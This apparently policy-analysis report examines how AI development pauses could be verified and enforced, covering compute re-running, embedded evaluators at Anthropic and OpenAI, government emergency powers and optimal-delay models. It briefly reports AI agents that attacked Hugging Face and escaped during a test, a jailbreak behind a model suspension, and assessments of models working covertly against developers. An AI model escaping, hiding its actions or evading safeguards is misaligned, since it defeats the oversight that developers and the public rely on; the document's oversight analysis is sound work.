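If a run were divided into 10,000 stretches, checking 300 of them at random would take 3 per cent of the original computing. The checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch if 1 per cent of the stretches were false, but only a 26 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent were.

Re-running declared work can expose a false account of it, but cannot reveal work that the developer left out of its declaration. Identical calculations can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, in which a developer might hide small changes. The method is very intrusive because inspectors need the code, data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Re-running the work in a sealed facility that outputs only whether the results match would reduce this problem. No international inspectorate currently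 checks frontier models by re-running developers' work.

Chips could be designed to keep a signed record of their computations, or not to run in a large cluster without a licence. Some chips can already prove which software they are running, but it is much harder to make a chip secure against a state that owns it and can take it apart. Older chips would also lack these features. Governments might fear that the country that designs the chips could use the licences to switch off other countries' chips.

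Several layers of verification give much better protection if they fail independently. Six independent layers that each missed half of all violations would together miss fewer than 2 per cent. But an undeclared data centre would have none of the inspectors' monitoring devices attached, so the layers would often fail together.

### Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites by following chip purchases and construction, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. They already do this, and it is highly intrusive because the other side has not consented. They may still miss a small project, or hesitate to publish what they know because doing so would reveal their sources.

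Whistleblowers can report a project's purpose, which satellite images cannot show. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme expanded greatly in the early 1970s, but the West learned much about its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Whistleblower channels require little access to a company's computers, but even honest reports may leak secrets, and malicious ones may cause false alarms. California's SB 53 already protects some AI employees who report serious dangers.

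Automated research would make whistleblowing less effective because fewer people would know about a secret project. Suppose each person on the project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent. With 10 people and many AI agents, it falls to 18 per cent.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" in making pacing commitments verifiable. Outsiders had previously worked under much tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

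Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026) adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

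Only METR has this top tier of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed was a test of these terms. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although they cannot check the conclusions themselves.

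Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But a business relationship can also compromise them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

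### OpenAI's narrower terms

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and they could not take its devices off the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

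On 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
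| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get important material, including source code, training data and some unreleased models. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause in training, these agreements would not assign anyone to confirm it.

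The limits on conversations with staff would also matter if OpenAI broke such a promise. If an employee told Apollo that one team had continued training during a pause, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could, however, say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that some can speak only to approved staff. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

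OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi says the stated reason concerned improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the firings may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

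Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors fits the evaluators' access better than their authority. Bank supervisors act for the state and can demand documents and order changes, and banks cannot choose their supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and agree on the terms with them.

There are also few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and build on decades of experience. He expects six evaluators at Anthropic to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents.

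METR can publish more than bank supervisors, who normally keep most of their findings confidential. But finding a problem does not ensure that the company fixes it. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but did not get the bank to correct them in time.

### When the forbidden activity is research

A ban on automated research is the hardest limit to check. Because agents can do research on the same chips that serve customers, inspectors have to judge the purpose of the work from the developer's records.

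Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 research tasks a week, and six evaluators each read 100 of them, or 0.6 per cent in total. If 1 per cent of the tasks were forbidden, the evaluators would see about six forbidden tasks a week. If only ten were forbidden, the evaluators would have about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any, and ten tasks might be enough for an important discovery.

Inspectors could use AI to read what they don't have time to read themselves, but its judgement may be poor. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' reports often omitted key details, contained errors or were overconfident.

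Evaluators who find a suspicious task must still decide what kind of research it is. Suppose agents build a tool that makes tests of a model run ten times faster. The company can honestly call this safety work because researchers can examine more of the model's behaviour, but the tool also speeds up experiments on the next model. If the company defines the categories itself, as Anthropic does under its 14-day rule, evaluators can check only whether it applies them consistently.

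Inspectors might find it easier to check where research results are used than why the research was done. A rule could allow safety research during a waiting period but forbid the developer to use the results in a new frontier model until the period ended. Inspectors would compare the new model's training code and design with its predecessor's and ask where each change came from. They would need to see the model architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR. The developer could also falsely claim that an idea came from research done after the waiting period.

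Inspectors must also know when a waiting period begins. Outsiders could not have timed a waiting period for the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished between July and October, because they did not know the models existed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. METR's experience supports this. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed its threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Even with 11 weeks of access and a numerical threshold, METR could not settle whether the models had crossed it, and inspectors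 asked to judge the purpose of research would have less to work with.

### How long a covert project could last

A covert project has to stay hidden long enough to achieve something. The table shows how long a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take at the chip speed the MIRI draft assumes. The last column assumes that training efficiency has tripled each year for two years.

| H100 chips | Electricity | Time today | Time two years later |
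|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 3.2 years | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 4 months | 13 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12 days | 1.3 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, between the sizes that Scher and colleagues consider easy and hard to find, could finish such a run in four months. These are minimum times, because frontier runs can be much larger and developers also need computing power for experiments.

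History gives a rough idea of how long projects stay secret. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, about two years after construction began, while Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme more than fifteen years after its expansion. If the chance of exposure is the same every month, an average of two years before exposure implies a chance of about 4 per cent a month, and half of all projects would still be secret after 17 months. An average of 14 years implies about 0.6 per cent a month, and half would still be secret after almost ten years. If better inspection raised the chance to 10 per cent a month, half would be exposed within seven months. These figures are illustrative, and projects that nobody ever discovered would make the true averages longer.

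A software-driven explosion might need less time than that. In the earlier feedback-loop example, a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency took 5.2 months with all of a developer's research compute and 52 months with a hundredth of it. The table gives the chance that such a project would finish before anyone exposed it.

| Share of research compute | Exposure risk 0.6 per cent a month | 4 per cent a month | 10 per cent a month |
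|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97 per cent | 81 per cent | 58 per cent |
| A tenth | 91 per cent | 52 per cent | 19 per cent |
| A hundredth | 73 per cent | 12 per cent | Under 1 per cent |

A smaller project takes longer but may also be harder to find. If using a hundredth of the compute instead of a tenth cut the monthly risk of detection from 4 to 0.6 per cent, the chance of finishing in secret would rise from 52 to 73 per cent. If progress depends on large experiments, the smaller project would take much longer and might never finish.

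The example also assumes that the project starts with AI that can already do all the research. A group without such a model would have to train or steal one, and inspectors might catch the group doing so. A developer that already had one could keep an undeclared copy of the weights, which fits on a few ordinary storage drives.

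## Government powers to order a halt in an emergency

Evaluators can report a dangerous acceleration, but they have no authority to stop it. In the United States, probably no official could lawfully order a company today to stop training a model or using one internally. Officials would have to rely on older laws that Congress passed for wars, foreign threats and exports. Export-control law is the only one they have used so far to take an AI model away from its users.

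### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were offline by midnight.

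The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon found it. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

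The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Neither the department nor Anthropic explained what had changed.

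The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never before issued one this broad. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

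A user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never obtains the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, although its order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers.

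Such an order is also hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 export-control law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual review. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

Export controls would be much less useful against an intelligence explosion inside a company. Rozenshtein thinks they apply most clearly to model weights. An order covering the weights would keep foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the model, away from it. American staff and the company's AI agents, which have no nationality, could continue training it.

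The White House can also ask a company to act voluntarily. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI did so, although Altman disliked the government "picking the customers". A request may be the fastest way to stop a training run, but it works only if the company agrees.

### Emergency economic powers and defence production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. An American company's runaway model does not fit that description well. The government could point to the company's foreign investors or customers, but a court might see this as a pretext.

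Trump used this law to restrict the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2020. Federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the law does not allow the president to restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Harvard Law Review considers the law an even weaker basis for the Fable order than export controls, in part because a model and its answers may also be informational materials.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could try to stop a training run by allocating its chips to something else. Nobody has used the Act this way, and a court might find that a power to direct production does not include a power to forbid research. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from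 Congress, even during the Korean War. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act only to make developers report large training runs and safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Another part of the Act may be more useful for a joint slowdown. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has arranged to meet a threat to national defence. Federal officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A president who wanted the leading developers to pause together could try to use it instead of waiting for Congress to pass an antitrust exemption, but the companies would still have to agree.

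### Europe, Britain, China and the American states

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

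These powers probably do not cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its explanatory text could support an argument that internal use is covered if it is essential to a product the company sells, but this is uncertain. Developers with powerful models already on the European market must assess risks that arise during development, so the Commission could more easily ask about an unreleased successor than stop it.

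Anthropic's June policy essay describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officials can seek fines from a company that fails to report, but the law gives them no power to halt training. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

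Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a halt. Ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an urgent threat of serious harm left no time for ordinary legislation. No government has used that power, and it would help little if the chips running the AI were abroad.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt unreleased research. But the government has other ways to stop a company. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they had the ride-hailing company Didi's app removed from app stores days after the company listed in New York. A Chinese laboratory told to stop training would probably obey, and would have little hope of overturning the order in court.

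### Proposals for new powers

Two proposals from 2024 would have covered training. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill for a federal agency that would license frontier AI. In a declared emergency, officials could have suspended permits and imposed a general moratorium on development. California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to be able to shut down both the model and its training. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a company that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

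In June, Amodei asked for the government to be able to block the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. By November, he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use as well.

The best-known bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. If the Department of Homeland Security found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department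 and the director of national intelligence, and would later have to check that the company had complied.

The bill's definitions leave several gaps:

- It applies to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a new model, however dangerous, although the department could update the definition by rule.
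- The listed actions include cutting off users and stopping a model from running, but not stopping a training run. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could argue that it may order this too.
- An incident must already have happened. Research that is merely speeding up would not count unless the model had also, for example, hidden its actions or pursued a goal its developer did not intend.
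- Incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would reach an event like the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test.

A company that defied a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic could pay the maximum for 11 years with the $81 billion it raised when it went public. The bill would also let the attorney general seek a court order, and that threat would probably matter more to a company that size.

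The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, clearly covers training. It would impose a general halt, without waiting for an emergency, on work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Developers could not modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, which might stop them from retraining a system to fix a dangerous fault.

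Neither bill has passed. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before the current Congress ends in early January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several AI measures but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

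### A report on a Friday afternoon

Suppose that in December 2026 an American developer finds that an unreleased model has done a month of research in four days. The model has followed its instructions, and nobody has been hurt.

No law clearly requires the company to tell anyone that day. California's list of reportable incidents includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not unusually fast research. Outside evaluators might notice, though their contracts limit what they can publish. The chief executive would probably call the White House or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Those requirements might give officials earlier warning.

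The company itself can stop the work within minutes by ending the jobs on its computers and saving the weights. If it refuses, the Commerce Department could send a letter that evening, as it did in June, but the company's American staff could carry on. The Justice Department could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, but it would have to identify a law the company was breaking. The president could issue an order under the Defense Production Act and leave the courts to decide later whether it was lawful. Many companies would obey even a legally doubtful order, especially if they depended on government contracts.

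The government would still depend on the company's engineers to carry out the order. Officials would need inspectors at every relevant data centre to confirm that the work had stopped and that nobody had moved a copy of the weights elsewhere.

The model is working at about 7.5 times the normal pace. If officials took until Monday to act, the model would make about three more weeks' worth of progress at the normal pace. A two-week court case before any halt would allow 15 weeks' worth. The government would therefore need the power to order a halt before defending the decision in court.

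The Kill Switch Act probably would not let the government order a halt in this case, because the model is unreleased and has done only what its developer intended. Under Amodei's November outline, an agency would already have a risk assessment from when internal use began, and could forbid further use. He has not specified how quickly the agency could act.

### Safeguards against abuse

The Fable order shows how a power to act without warning can raise suspicions of favouritism. In March the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but outsiders could not rule that out because Commerce had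 published neither its evidence nor a general standard.

Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to the four named risks and include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An expiry date and quick court review would help too. Existing and proposed powers differ considerably on both:

| Power | When an order ends | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's Fable 5 order | When Commerce withdraws it | Limited court review |
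| AI Kill Switch Act | No expiry date | Petition the department within 48 hours; go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| British emergency regulations | After 30 days, or 7 if Parliament does not approve them | Ordinary court review |
| US restraining order issued without notice | After 14 days unless the judge extends it or the company consents | Ask the judge to lift it, on two days' notice |

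Under the Kill Switch Act, the department would have five days to answer a petition, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have to report each order to Congress, but it could leave a shutdown in place indefinitely unless a court intervened.

An expiry date offers little protection if the official who issued the order can renew it alone. Emergencies under the 1977 economic powers law lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and successive presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. A better rule might let an official stop a training run for a few days but require a judge's approval for anything longer. American surveillance law has a similar rule for emergencies, in which the attorney general can authorise surveillance for foreign intelligence but must apply to a court within seven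 days. The judge reviewing a halt would need independent technical advice, because the company and the government would probably disagree about the danger, as they did over Fable 5.

A mistaken halt to training would also do less harm to the public than a mistaken shutdown of a product. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when it became unavailable. After a halt to training, a developer can resume from its last saved copy of the model, and customers can keep using the existing one in the meantime. If 100,000 H100 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million, not counting any lead the company lost. This is a reason to let officials stop training on weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a public model, although American law currently gives them a stronger basis for withdrawing the model.

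## How fast to go, if the pace can be chosen

If governments and developers could reliably control the pace of AI research, they would still have to decide how fast to go. A slower pace gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it delays the benefits, and some people will die before receiving them.

### A formula for the best delay

Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything of value. Safety research lowers the risk by the same proportion every year, so after a delay of *t* years it is

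*p* × *e*^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the number of years the research takes to cut the risk by about 63 per cent. Each year of delay also costs a fraction *c* of the total value at stake. Waiting is worthwhile while another year removes more risk than it costs. That stops being true once the remaining risk has fallen to *c* × *T*, so the best delay is

*t* = *T* × ln(*p* / (*cT*))

If *p* is already below *c* × *T*, the best delay is zero.

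| Initial risk (*p*) | Research time (*T*) | Yearly cost (*c*) | Best delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 2 years | 1 per cent | 4.6 years | 2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2 years | 5 per cent | 1.4 years | 10 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 years | 1 per cent | 1.8 years | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 years | 5 per cent | None | 5 per cent |

When some delay is worthwhile, the initial risk affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at the end. Two people who put the initial risk at 5 and 50 per cent, but agree about everything else in the third row, would both go ahead once the risk fell to 2 per cent. The first would expect to wait 1.8 years and the second 6.4.

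Slower safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a 20 per cent risk and a loss of 1 per cent for each year of delay, the best delay is 1.8 years if *T* is six months, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The best delay reaches a maximum of 7.4 years when *T* is also 7.4 years. If *T* is 20 years, waiting achieves too little to justify any delay.

### What the formula leaves out

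The formula's most important omission is how well people use the time. If researchers waste half of it, *T* doubles. In the table's first row, a developer that had planned to wait 4.6 years would finish with a risk of 6.3 per cent instead of 2 per cent. In the second row, no delay would be worthwhile any more. The case for a slowdown therefore depends partly on how many researchers and chips move to safety work during it.

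Amodei wants to use the time for public deliberation as well as alignment research. Deliberation reduces *p* only if "disaster" includes political failures, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

Research may be unable to reduce some of the risk. If that is true of half of the 20 per cent, only the other 10 percentage points affect the timing, and the best delay in the first row falls from 4.6 to 3.2 years. The formula also assumes that waiting creates no new danger, which would be false if a less careful competitor took the lead or unused computing power built up during a pause.

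### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates the harm of waiting from death rates. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His analysis takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of people alive today and leaves out future generations.

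He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it now therefore raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33 per cent.

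When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, he gets a close relative of the formula above. The yearly cost is about 2.4 per cent, the difference between a death rate of 1 in 40 and one of 1 in 1,400. A small correction allows for the fact that people who die during the delay lose nothing if AI would have killed them anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
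|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, except when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses fairly slowly.

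But the death rate he assumes is too high for short delays. If 1 in 40 people died each year, there would be about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own daily figure. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, because the world's population is fairly young and most of its deaths lie further in the future. At that rate, his formula gives a delay of 4.4 years instead of the 2.6 years in the table, and roughly ten years instead of 8 months. So even for someone who cares only about people now alive, the case for waiting is stronger than his table suggests.

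His results also change with how people value their future years. The 8-month delay grows to 2.6 years if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the delay disappears. Adding an ordinary degree of risk aversion raises it to 1.1 years, after which the developer would go ahead despite an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone.

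People would also disagree about the pace because they have different amounts to lose. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than a healthy young person, who can wait longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further.

### Moving fast early and pausing late

Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before they deploy it widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them.

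In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists and 25 per cent a year for the next year. After that, the rate drops to 5 or 10 per cent a year, and eventually to 2 per cent. If AGI already existed and the initial risk was 20 per cent, the best pause would last 1.3 years and would leave a risk of about 10 per cent.

If AGI was five years away and safety research before then cut the risk by only 5 per cent a year, the advice to a developer that could choose its speed would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would have. With an initial risk of 80 per cent, the advice would be to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

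The advice to hurry follows from these rates, which are assumptions. In the model, AGI is also harmless until a single moment of launch. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual but expects his reasoning to still apply. Whether it does is doubtful for an intelligence explosion, because the most dangerous work could happen inside a company before any launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test. If an AGI can cause a catastrophe before it is deployed, building it sooner also brings that danger sooner.

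Some commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rejected its starting point, objecting that people alive today want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue, whatever happens to their own lifespans. Bostrom answered that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics but thinks its implications are worth working out. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that was badly aligned, or that served only the powerful, could leave people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death.

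The commenters also asked why he gave so little attention to other ways of extending life. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay better for people now alive. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, "abhorrent".

### Counting future people

Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. A civilisation that spread through space could last for billions of years, so a short delay would take up only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

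That implies a yearly loss of about one billionth. With a 20 per cent risk and a *T* of two years, the best delay is 37 years. The loss is ten million times smaller than in the first row of the table, but the delay is only eight times as long, because safety research removes most of the risk early on. The 37-year figure assumes that research can eventually reduce the risk to two in a billion.

Waiting is riskier if superintelligence could also remove other dangers. If those dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, someone who counts future people should wait 7.8 years instead of 37. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so a new safety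 technique might simply encourage them to deploy AI sooner.

### One year, ten years or twenty

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while the AI Futures Project wants about a decade. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, contrasted "maybe a decade or so" of development with "just a single year" in Axios' *First look* (2026). ControlAI wants 20 years without superintelligence, and the MIRI draft treaty has no end date.

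For each target, the table gives one set of assumptions that would justify it. The values are illustrative, and the people who proposed the targets did not derive them this way.

| Target | Initial risk (*p*) | Research time (*T*) | Yearly cost (*c*) | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's year or two | 10 per cent | 1 year | 2.5 per cent | 1.4 years |
| AI Futures Project's decade | 50 per cent | 4 years | 1 per cent | 10 years |
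| ControlAI's 20 years | 95 per cent | 10 years | 1 per cent | 22.5 years |

Amodei's optimism about AI gives him more reason to avoid delay. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which suggests a short *T*. But his target also reflects what he considers achievable, since he wants to slow down without losing the American lead.

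The AI Futures Project has more to accomplish in its decade. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants time to solve alignment, share AI's benefits and avoid giving a few people unprecedented power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. A broader definition of disaster raises *p*, and political institutions probably change more slowly than training methods.

Those who want a prohibition lasting decades must believe both that the risk is high and that safety research is slow. If *p* is 95 per cent but *T* is only a year, a yearly loss of 1 per cent from delay justifies waiting only 4.6 years. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help make it safe. Raising and educating them would take decades.

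For someone who thinks the risk is low, pessimism about safety research shortens the best delay rather than lengthening it. If *T* in Amodei's row were four years instead of one, the best delay would be zero.

A very long halt also has to survive changes of government and attempts to cheat. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the AI Futures Project's view that even a well-run full stop might collapse within a decade or so, leading to another dangerous race. The group therefore prefers to let capabilities rise slowly while an agreement lasts. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse destroys half the value at stake, the expected loss from each year of delay rises by 2.5 percentage points. This cuts the ten-year delay in the table to about five years.

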